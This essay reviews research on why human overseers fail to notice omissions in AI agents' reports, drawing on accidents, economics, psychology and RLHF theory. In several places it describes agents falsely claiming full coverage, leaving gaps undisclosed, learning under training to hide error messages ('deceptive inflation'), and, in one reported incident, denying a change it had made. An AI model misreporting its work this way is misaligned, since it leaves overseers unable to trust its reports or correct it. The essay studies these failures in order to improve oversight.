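Medical scoring has a version of the rule that treats missing measurements as normal. APACHE II, a 1985 score that estimates how ill an intensive-care patient is, adds points for abnormal values of twelve physiological measurements, and a missing measurement usually adds none. A reasonable argument for this is that doctors tend to order tests when they are worried about the result, so an unordered test is weak evidence that the result would have been normal. But a patient whose blood nobody had time to test gets the same zero as a patient whose blood was normal, and the total is too low if the unmeasured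 value was abnormal.

Two industrial accidents show the inference failing in control rooms. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed only whether the device that opened the valve had power, not whether the valve was open. When the power went off, the lamp went dark, and the operators thought the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before they closed a second valve behind the first, and part of the reactor core melted.

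The dark lamp accurately reflected the command but gave no information about the result. An AI agent's report can have the same defect if the agent bases it on what it intended to do. In the earlier example from Yang and colleagues, the coding agent reported that its repair would create the missing database tables. It had written the instructions for creating them but had not confirmed that the tables existed.

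The blackout of 14 August 2003 involved a failure of delivery, the premise behind McGrew's third question. Shortly after 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The operators' screens did not show the failure, and for more than an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. A neighbouring company telephoned about trouble on a shared line, but they discounted the call, which did not fit what their own system showed. Three major lines then failed within about 40 minutes, and the disturbance eventually cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

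In terms of the formula, the operators were relying on a value of $m$ close to 100% when it had dropped to zero. A dead alarm is as silent as a working one on a healthy grid. The usual engineering remedy is a heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals to show that the monitor is still running, so that people who expect the signal can treat its absence as a sign of trouble.

### When silence should count as bad news

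The heartbeat works because it changes what happens when all is well. The formula given earlier assumed that a clean item never gets a mention. Now let $n$ be the chance that the agent explicitly reports a clean file as clean. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)(1-n)}$$

If $n$ = 0, the result is the same as before. If $n$ = $m$, a blank carries no information. If $n$ is larger than $m$, a blank makes a problem more likely. With $p$ = 10%, $m$ = 50% and $n$ = 80%, for example, it raises the chance of a problem from 10% to about 22%. An overseer therefore needs to know what her agent usually writes about clean files before she decides what a blank means. A report format with an explicit entry for "not checked" relies on the same effect.

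Economists reached a stronger conclusion by thinking about sellers. Disclosure theory, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out in separate 1981 papers, assumes that a seller knows the quality of his product and can reveal it or keep quiet, but can't lie about it. Gurney and colleagues describe the argument. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and a buyer who sees no figure assumes the average, 50. Every seller above 50 does better by revealing his figure, so only those below 50 stay quiet. The buyer works this out and lowers her assumption to 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then reveal their figures, and she lowers her assumption again. This process, known as unravelling, ends when the buyer takes silence to mean the worst possible quality.

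Applied to file reviews, the theory predicts that an agent that had opened 36 of 40 files would report that figure, so that nobody mistook it for one that had opened 20. An overseer who saw no figure would assume the review was very poor. But this reasoning requires that the reader knows the information exists, that the reader knows the reporter has it, and that the reporter cannot lie. AI reports often fail to meet these conditions. The 409 false claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench show how badly the last one can fail. When agents can freely claim completeness, there is little reason to expect one agent's honest figure to make others stop omitting theirs.

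Even where the conditions hold, people tend not to follow the reasoning through to the end. Gurney and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment and one study of market data that support the theory, but judge that most of the evidence goes against it. They describe a study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo of films that studios released without showing them to critics first. A studio with a good film would normally want reviews, so audiences should have taken the missing reviews as a warning. Yet these films earned significantly more than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed, usually lukewarmly.

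Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory more directly in "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other player then guessed it. The guesser earned more for accurate guesses, while the first player earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was. Players mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Guessers who got no number were suspicious, but not suspicious enough, and guessed too high on average.

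Guessers in the game became more sceptical when they could learn the true number after each round. An overseer seldom gets such feedback, because an undiscovered omission looks to her like another blank that turned out fine.

Silence is bad news in the economic account and good news in the conversational one because the silent party wants something different in each. Grice's speaker wants to inform the listener and would mention a problem, while the seller wants to look good and would mention a success. Madsen and Yousefi, in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, offer a way to connect the two accounts. They suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between what a source would like its audience to believe and a constraint on what it can say, such as the need to be accurate. When both are present, silence suggests that the source does not believe what it would have liked to say.

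An agent that had finished its review would have every reason to write "I read all 40 files". If the agent tends to avoid outright falsehoods, the absence of that sentence is evidence that the review is unfinished, even though the report doesn't admit it. If the agent makes false claims freely, the overseer learns little from either the sentence or its absence. Grok-4.6, which made few false claims in OverclaimBench but left about two thirds of its gaps undisclosed, is closer to the first kind of agent, so a reader who noticed the sentence missing from one of its reports would have good reason to ask whether it had read every file.

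### Withheld information in conversation

People may read silence differently in conversation, and overseers now get many of their reports in a chat window. Gurney and colleagues tested for this difference in three online experiments, comparing conversations with the more usual written listing.

In the first, 1,811 participants imagined choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles with friends and rated how keen they were to go, from 0 to 100. Some saw a modified page from the review site Yelp that listed the restaurant's hygiene grade as A, B, C, a dash, or "Not Reported by Owner". Others heard a recorded phone call to the restaurant, in which the person answering gave a grade, explained that the restaurant didn't have one, or declined to share it. When the grade was missing, participants who heard the call were much less willing to eat there than those who saw the page, and they were more likely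 to remember afterwards that it was missing. A pause before the refusal lowered their ratings further. Participants who got both the call and the page reacted less strongly than those who got only the call.

The second experiment, with 905 participants, replaced the restaurant's employee with the Google Assistant. Participants either heard a recording of the exchange or read it as a chat. Both made them more sceptical of a missing grade than the Yelp page did, and the recording had a somewhat larger effect than the chat.

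In these two experiments, the wording of the refusal varied along with the medium, which weakened the comparison. The third, with 801 participants, kept the wording identical. Participants considering whether to hire a dog walker either read in a screenshot or heard from the Google Assistant that he "has not enabled the customer references feature on his account". Those who heard it were less likely to hire him and more likely to recall that there were no references.

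The study does not show that chat makes overseers alert to omissions. In every conversation, someone stated that the information was missing, so participants never had to notice a blank. The closest thing to a true blank was the dash on the Yelp page, and people reacted least in that condition. A restaurant or dog walker with something to sell, not the assistant, withheld the information. The choices were also hypothetical, although the paper cites reviews of earlier research in which hypothetical and real choices gave similar results.

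The experiments suggest that a reader may take an AI agent's statement "I did not open these 13 files" more seriously in a chat than the same fact in a table. This would help only with gaps that the agent discloses.

### How training can exploit the reading of silence

So far we have assumed that $m$ is a fixed property of the agent, but it may not be, because people's reactions to reports and logs influence how developers train the agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A program learns to predict those choices, and training then pushes the agent towards behaviour that the program scores highly. If the person treats a blank as good news, training can reward the agent for leaving blanks.

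Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens. Earlier theory had assumed that the person sees everything the agent does. They assume instead that the person sees only some observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about what probably happened. Write $G(\vec{s})$ for the true value of a sequence of events $\vec{s}$, $O(\vec{s})$ for what the person sees of it, and $B$ for the person's beliefs. If the same events always produce the same observations, standard RLHF ends up rewarding

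$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}')\right]$$

Training rewards how good the work looks to the person reading the log. This apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is the average value of all the sequences that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The overestimation error, $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, $G$.

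Their main example is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If a normal installation fails, an error appears in the log and the evaluator marks the attempt down. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. When $p_{\text{hide}}$ is low enough, the agent's best strategy under training is to discard the errors.

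An agent can learn to hide errors even when the evaluator is suspicious of blanks. In one simulated case, the evaluator thought a blank was equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, but it still looked better to her than a visible error, so the agent learned to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an agent leads overseers to overestimate its performance more than the truly best strategy would, and looks better as a result. The term applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

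Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the agent installs the NumPy package, and a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. If the evaluator assumes that a blank means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to switch on detailed logging, which fills the log with text she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour with her adviser going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. An overseer who distrusts every blank may end up with reports so long that important omissions are harder to find.

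Lang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if the strategy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly the best one, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Appearance and reality agree on average if, for example, the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because she would then know $m$. They regard that case as unrealistic.

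The experiments used small simulated tasks and a simulated evaluator that follows a simple mathematical rule, so they confirm the theory's predictions without testing real people or language models. Lang and colleagues also leave out the case in which the agent tells the evaluator how the work went, because their evaluator's observations come from the environment, like a log. Writing the report gives the agent more control over what the evaluator sees, so I expect the incentive to be at least as strong in that case, but the theorem does not cover it.

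Some of the damage may be avoidable. When the training procedure accounted for what the simulated evaluator could and couldn't see, it found the truly best strategy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the even-odds case above, the agent kept hiding errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to distinguish a clean success from a success with error messages switched off. Lang and colleagues also suggest paying for full observation of some attempts, or letting the evaluator question the agent, though they note that nobody yet knows how to ensure the answers reflect what the agent knows.

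Later experiments with people suggest the same. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others, which found that RLHF can make models more convincing to evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct.

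## Why reviewers do not notice or do not ask

An overseer who approves the invented 40-file review either didn't notice that the report omits most of the files, or noticed and didn't ask. Whether she notices depends mostly on her attention and what she already knows about the task, while whether she asks depends more on how much trouble a question would cause her, how much she trusts the agent, and what she has to check before she signs.

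### Judging from what is on the page

Omission neglect is the tendency to judge from the information given without allowing for what is missing. The psychologists David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes began studying it with colleagues in the early 1990s, mostly by showing people incomplete product descriptions.

Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, report that people who know only a few facts about a product often form extreme opinions of it with high confidence, when they should hold a moderate opinion without much confidence. Some readers treat the product description as complete. Others assume that whatever is missing resembles what is there, so that a beautiful product must also work well. An overseer who reads a careful account of two faults could likewise assume that the agent took equal care over the files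 the account doesn't mention.

In one of their experiments, 39 students read about a fictitious pen. The description gave four good features, such as a special grip, and left out four other important ones, such as whether the ink smeared. Students in a neutral mood rated their intention to buy the pen at 5.0 on a seven-point scale. They then rated all eight features. The four omitted features averaged 5.1, not far below the 5.8 for the four described.

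Mantel and colleagues were mainly interested in mood. They first put some students in a good mood, using associations with words such as "kittens". These students gave lower ratings for buying the pen (3.8) and for the missing features (4.3), as if they had noticed that something was missing. Each group had only about 20 students, so that result needs support from larger studies. The neutral group is closer to an ordinary reader, and its members were fairly keen to buy the pen even though they knew only half of what mattered about it.

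Some conditions reduce omission neglect. Mantel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people noticed more omissions if they knew the type of product well, had settled their criteria before reading, or were prompted by the researchers to consider what was missing. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, people also detected omissions more often when judging something near and concrete than something distant and abstract. A prompt may have to be blunt, though, because in experiments described in Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*, people forgave deliberate nondisclosure too easily and may not have suspected a motive for it unless something flagged it strongly.

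These experiments tested product descriptions, not reports by AI agents. Unlike a shopper, an overseer has a professional duty to be critical, which should help her. But most shoppers know what a pen is supposed to do, while an overseer may have handed the task to an agent because she doesn't know the files well.

### Present and absent cues

Absent information is also harder to learn from. In the late 1960s, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck at lit displays. Two displays were alike except that one had an extra mark, such as a dot. When food followed the display with the dot, the pigeons soon learned to peck only at that one. When food followed the display without the dot, most of them kept pecking at both, even though the dot distinguished the displays equally well in each case.

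People learn more easily from the presence of a cue than from its absence, which is called the feature-positive effect. Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst found it in adults in 1980. Their participants had to work out what made some patterns of symbols "good", and did much better when the distinguishing feature was an extra symbol than when it was a missing one.

The effect suggests that overseers will learn from experience to spot warning signs that appear in a report more readily than those that consist of something missing. After a few bad releases, an overseer may learn to worry when a report contains the words "I could not run the tests". She is less likely to learn to worry when a report doesn't mention tests, although that could be just as reliable a sign of trouble. This is an extrapolation, because participants in these experiments saw simple patterns and did not have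 to read long texts such as reports.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a situation closer to the overseer's. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with one branch for each group of causes. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a last one labelled "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

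People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the failures to "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed, so the causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems". Based on the estimates for the full tree, that category should have risen to 46.8% when the starting system, ignition and vandalism were missing, but participants gave it 14.0%. It should have risen to 61.1% when the battery, fuel system and other engine problems were missing, but they gave it 22.7%. Participants spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see.

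Anyone who drives knows that a flat battery can stop a car from starting, so these participants had the knowledge to notice the gap but didn't recall it while reading. Professional mechanics also gave the missing causes too little weight. This qualifies the finding that expertise helps people notice omissions, since knowing a subject helps little unless the reader recalls what should be there before the text directs her attention elsewhere.

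In 1988, Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested that part of the shift could instead come from people redefining the branches. Someone who sees no branch for the battery may reasonably count a flat battery as a fault of the starting system. The figures above therefore probably overstate how much people overlooked. But an overseer can also stretch a category this way, by assuming that a heading such as "authentication" covers files that the agent never opened.

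The summary of *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive to what had been left out". It also says that a branch seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two separate pieces. A report that spreads one fault over two paragraphs could therefore make that fault seem more important, without giving the reader any more reason to think about the files the report doesn't mention.

### What an automated aid fails to flag

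Automation researchers call it an "omission error" when a person fails to respond to a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. The term refers to the operator's failure to act, but that failure often begins with information missing from what the aid shows.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured such errors in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to changes on a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced most of these changes. The researchers told these students that the gauges were perfectly reliable but the aid was not, and they set the aid to miss six changes. Both groups could see those six changes on the gauges, but students without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time, and students with it only 59% of the time.

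Relying on the aid was reasonable, since it was useful for most of the flight. The harm came from using it instead of looking at the gauges. Similarly, an overseer whose report mentions two files may open only those two, even though she would have sampled more widely without the report. The comparison is imperfect, because the students could see the correct reading by glancing at another part of the screen. The overseer has to open and understand a file, which takes longer, so she has more reason to rely on the report.

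### Physicians and programmers reviewing AI work

Two experiments have measured how well people catch planted errors in AI output. In a 2025 study by Biro and others in *npj Digital Medicine*, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, some false statements and some harmful omissions.

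At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four. On average, a physician missed two thirds of them, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 80% that the drafts reduced their mental workload. The study simulated an inbox, so no patient depended on the answers. Physicians may take more care with people they know, and less at the end of a clinic with a hundred messages waiting.

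Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed reviewers' behaviour in more detail. Their 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

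Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect, since they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others.

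These were defects in the agent's work rather than gaps in a report, so the figures do not measure how often reviewers miss omissions. But a silent defect is like an omission in that nothing on the screen shows the reader where to look, and the study recorded how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
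| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28. Few participants failed through inaction. The largest drop came where they had to decide what might be wrong, and in 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code.

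One task shows why generic checks miss omissions. The agent had to write a function that totalled a member's charges, including refunds and cancellations, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a sensible test such as entering a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance would not be zero, but only a participant already thinking about refunds would try that. Similarly, an overseer who rereads the whole security report won't discover the 13 unopened files unless she is thinking about how many files there are.

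Knowledge of programming helped participants resolve the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the research on omission neglect, which finds that knowing a subject helps people notice what is missing. Practice at delegating to AI agents may not provide that knowledge.

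Performance also improved from 27.8% in the first round of tasks to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted what they found more accurately. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed as they improved, so an overseer's confidence in a report is little evidence that she has missed nothing.

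### Are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

Psychological research suggests that omissions are harder to notice than false statements, which fits the fact that an omission leaves no sentence to doubt. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, tentatively draws the same conclusion from simulation studies.

The physicians' results don't fit this expectation. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, which suggests that human reviewers may not share machine judges' marked weakness on omissions.

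The published totals also support this. Physicians missed two thirds of the errors, so on average about 13.3 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft. No draft had fewer than 13 misses, so none can have had many more than 14. Whichever drafts contained the omissions, physicians missed those drafts about as often as the others.

However, such a small study can't establish that the two kinds of error are equally hard to catch. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. The small number of errors is a more serious limit than the small number of physicians. In the coding study, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. With only four planted errors, a researcher who happened to choose omissions that were easy to catch and false statements that were hard to catch could hide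 a real difference or create one that doesn't exist.

The setting may also have made the omissions easier to catch than usual. Each physician had the patient's message next to the draft, so if the patient asked about chest pain and a repeat prescription, the physician could see that the reply should cover both. The overseer of a file review has no list of what the report should cover unless she makes one. False statements can also be hard to catch in some settings, because a wrong dose reads as fluently as a right one, and the reader has to know the correct dose or look it up. To catch either an omission or an error of this kind, she needs knowledge that isn't in the text, which could explain the similar rates.

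In the study, a group of practising physicians missed most errors of both kinds, false statements and omissions, while finding the drafts trustworthy. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that she would catch a false statement just because it is there to read. It is still plausible that omissions are harder for people to catch, particularly in open-ended reports, but this needs a direct test with many errors of each kind.

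### Why a noticed gap does not become a question

If the overseer does notice that the report mentions only two of the 40 files, she may first try to explain the gap to herself. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, argue that people who detect missing information often infer what it would have been, and that these inferences make them feel less uncertain. The overseer might decide that the agent listed only the files with problems. This guess is reasonable, but once she has made it, she no longer feels that anything is missing, so she has no question to ask.

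#### What a question costs

A question takes time to write and the answer takes time to read and check, so asking about every blank would use up much of the time that the agent saved. Let $P$ be the chance that a blank hides a problem, $q$ the chance that a question would bring the problem to light, $L$ the loss if it stays hidden, and $c$ the cost of asking. The question is worth asking if

$$P \cdot q \cdot L > c$$

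When the overseer doesn't know which 27 files the agent read, the chance of a problem in a blank file is 4.6%, as calculated earlier. If a question has an even chance of revealing the problem, and a problem that reaches customers takes 20 hours to repair, asking about that file is worth up to about 28 minutes of her time. But if she assumes the blank is normal and puts the chance of a problem at 0.1%, the same question is worth only 36 seconds.

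By her own estimate, she is right not to ask. Urging her to ask more will achieve little unless she also changes her view of what a blank means. By the same calculation, questions that cover many blanks at once are more worthwhile. Asking "Which files did you not open?" takes about as much effort as asking about a single file, and it covers all 38.

Checking a draft can take a lot of time even when the draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. Yet they reported no significant time savings, because they remained accountable for the reports and still had to verify everything. Physicians under more pressure could save that time by verifying less, and their edited drafts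 might look much the same.

#### Trust after success

Each time a report turns out well, reviewers see less reason to question the next one. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One reported checking the system's work at first but stopping after seeing that it did a good job. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Several knew they were checking less and considered it a reasonable tradeoff.

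A visible failure can interrupt the habit, though perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. If the pattern holds, an overseer who catches an agent leaving something out may question its next report closely, then become less careful after a single good one.

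Relaxing after success makes sense only when success is good evidence of reliability, and undiscovered omissions, as noted earlier, look like successes too.

#### Who is responsible for asking

The person who approves an agent's work is formally responsible for it, but she may act as if checking were part of the agent's job. In the coding study, one participant copied in the instructions and asked the agent to handle the edge cases, and another had it generate the tests. Delegating the tests can work well if the person understands what they cover. Otherwise nobody has independently judged what could be wrong, even though the log shows plenty of testing.

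Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In later work with the flight simulator, Mosier, Skitka and others found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had failed to announce. Each member may have expected the other to be watching, or both may have relied on the same aid.

What people have to justify seems to affect how well they use automated aids. In "Accountability and automation bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors with the automated aid than people who had to justify something else, or nothing. For AI reports, this suggests that an overseer would ask different questions if told to account for every file than if told to approve releases promptly, although the experiment tested neither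 instruction.

#### Approval that does not depend on completeness

A study of police supervisors shows that a reviewer can judge a report to be less complete without rejecting it. Axon's Draft One software drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. The US Justice Department's COPS Office explains that such software, like the audio-only scribes described earlier, works only from sound, so departments encourage officers to narrate what is happening. A deputy police chief in Anchorage told the EFF, a digital-rights group, that the tool can't pick up something an officer saw but didn't mention aloud, such as an open window.

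In a study by Adams and colleagues, 92 supervisors with an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports made 354 evaluations of 80 police reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation that has campaigned against AI-written police reports, officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and their guesses were no better than chance.

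Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy. They also rated them lower on completeness, though the paper's summary gives no separate significance test for that difference. Adams and colleagues report that all six ratings favoured the conventional reports, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. But a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several measures at once, so the six ratings are weaker evidence than six separate results.

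Despite the lower ratings, supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group. Rejecting nearly four reports in five can make a review process look demanding, even if the reviewers' decisions have little to do with whether information is missing.

The ACLU took the lower ratings as a sign that experienced managers were not fooled by the quality of AI writing. Adams and colleagues were less reassured, because the supervisors' doubts did not affect what they approved. The researchers conclude that supervisors applying their standards of quality do not catch the gap that a transcript-only tool creates. This is plausible, but the difference in completeness may also have been too small to change a decision. If reviewers divided their attention evenly, about 89 evaluations concerned AI-assisted reports, so the study could also have missed a true difference in approval of up to roughly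 ten percentage points.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a different system. In the study, 24 experts compared 113 pairs of reports, one in each pair written with the software and one without, and rated the two kinds comparable in completeness. The software's developers ran the study and had an interest in the outcome, though the experts didn't know which report was which. Both this study and the previous one relied on readers' ratings of completeness, and a reader who doesn't know there was an open window can easily rate a report that omits it as complete.

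#### Questions in medical handovers

When doctors and nurses go off shift, they tell their replacements about each patient, and the replacements can ask questions on the spot. O'Brien, Flanagan and colleagues studied these questions in "Anybody on this list that you're more worried about?" (2016), using recordings of handovers between 27 pairs of nurses and 18 pairs of resident physicians at an American veterans' hospital.

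Virtually all the handovers included questions, and the person taking over asked most of them. Many were requests for information that would help with understanding a patient's condition and planning the shift. Others were meant to check whether both people interpreted the case the same way. People asked these questions in response to what the other person had just said, and the researchers doubted that a fixed checklist could reproduce them.

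People responsible for what happens next ask questions when asking is easy and expected. An overseer reading a finished report has fewer cues to ask, because she can't see a colleague pause or hesitate over a patient. She can still question an agent in the chat window, without worrying about seeming to criticise a colleague. The study did not measure how many omissions the questions uncovered, so we can't tell from it how many an overseer would catch by asking more.

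A conversation that seems to have gone well can still leave out the main point. For "Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication" (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed paediatric interns after handovers. They asked each outgoing intern what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient, then compared this with what the incoming intern named. The most important item was not communicated 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had been. Tasks to be done were communicated more often (65%) than background knowledge about the patient (38%).

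Both sides nevertheless rated the handovers highly. When a point was missed, the incoming intern didn't know it and the outgoing intern thought they had made it, so neither had a reason to raise it again. Familiarity between colleagues may add to this confidence in the handover. A summary by the receiver might have exposed the gap, but neither person felt the need for one.

The finding also applies to the overseer's own instructions, because she is the sender when she gives the agent its task. She may overrate how clearly she said what the report should contain. If she asked for "a security review of the payment service", she may believe she asked for an account of all 40 files. When the report arrives without that account, she may assume the agent skipped nothing.

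#### When the answer is false

When an overseer questions an agent, the answer is another report from the same source. If the agent misunderstood what it had done, it may repeat the mistake, and the overseer may feel surer than before she asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent left a change out of its report and denied having made it when the user asked.

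## How shared mental models help and mislead

An overseer can ask about a gap only after she notices it, and what she notices depends on what she expected the report to contain. These expectations come from what psychologists call a mental model, a person's organised understanding of how something works, which lets them explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A shared mental model is the overlap between the mental models of people who work together. For example, two colleagues who have both maintained a payment service would both expect a security review of it to cover the refund code.

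### Knowledge of the task, the team and the situation

Team researchers used the idea of shared mental models to explain how expert crews coordinate with so little talk. *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) proposed that members of such crews have compatible knowledge of their equipment, their task, one another and how they interact. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes a definition of shared mental models as "knowledge structures held by members of a team" that let them form accurate expectations of the task, coordinate their actions and adapt to each other.

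Later researchers reduced the four areas to knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team. Knowledge of the current situation is usually called situation awareness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the environment. It needs separate treatment here because it goes out of date fastest.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the file review | Blank that it could expose |
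|---|---|---|
| Task | A security review of this service should cover 40 files | No account of the other 38 |
| Team | This agent seldom admits to skipping files | No statement of coverage |
| Current situation | A colleague rewrote the refund code yesterday | No mention of the new code |

A shared mental model differs from trust, which is a willingness to rely on someone. An overseer can trust an agent while knowing almost nothing about how it works. Learning that it seldom reports the files it skips should make her trust it less when its report mentions no skipped files.

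Common ground is closer to a shared model, but it requires more. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's "Grounding in Communication" (1991) describes it as what people both know and know that they both know. They build it by checking, as they talk, that each has understood the other well enough for their purpose. If the overseer knows that the service has 40 files and the agent's file listing also shows 40, their information overlaps. The number becomes common ground only when one mentions it and the other confirms it.

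### How an expectation turns a blank into a surprise

Suppose two overseers receive the same report, which lists two faults in a payment service, each in a different file. One overseer maintains the service and knows that it has 40 files, so expects the report to account for all of them and wonders about the other 38. The other is standing in for a colleague and has never looked at the code. He expects only a list of faults, which the report gives him, so he could reread it carefully and still find nothing to ask about.

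The maintainer can't tell from the number alone which 13 files the agent never opened. If she also knows the files by name, she can ask whether the agent opened particular ones. If the answers are true, asking about three files picked at random gives her a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 13, and asking about five raises it to 88%. She would probably prefer to ask about the files where a fault would do the most harm, but to pick those she has to know what each file does. The stand-in can't choose this way, though he could still ask which files the agent skipped if someone had taught him to ask that about every review. A standard report format relies on the same idea, with the expectations written down in advance.

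As the fault-tree experiment showed, the overseer also has to have the expectation in mind while she reads, so it may help her to write down what the report should contain before she opens it.

A wrong expectation can hide an omission. Suppose the service had only 27 files when the maintainer last worked on it, but has more now. If the agent reports that it read 27 files, the number matches her expectation and she feels reassured. If the agent took that number from her outdated instructions, they share the same mistaken view of the task.

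### Evidence from human teams

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), John Mathieu and colleagues tested whether shared models help teams. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related to one another, and the researchers measured how similar the two partners' ratings were. Pairs with more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, went on to work together better and perform better. How the partners worked together fully accounted for the statistical link between similar models and performance, which suggests that similar models helped only by changing what the partners did.

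The result holds across many studies, though the relationship is moderate. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition covering 3,738 groups. Having similar or accurate mental models correlated with performance at 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance between teams. The correlation was 0.42 when someone rated the team's performance but 0.26 for objective measures such as simulation scores, perhaps because raters give teams credit for simply looking well coordinated.

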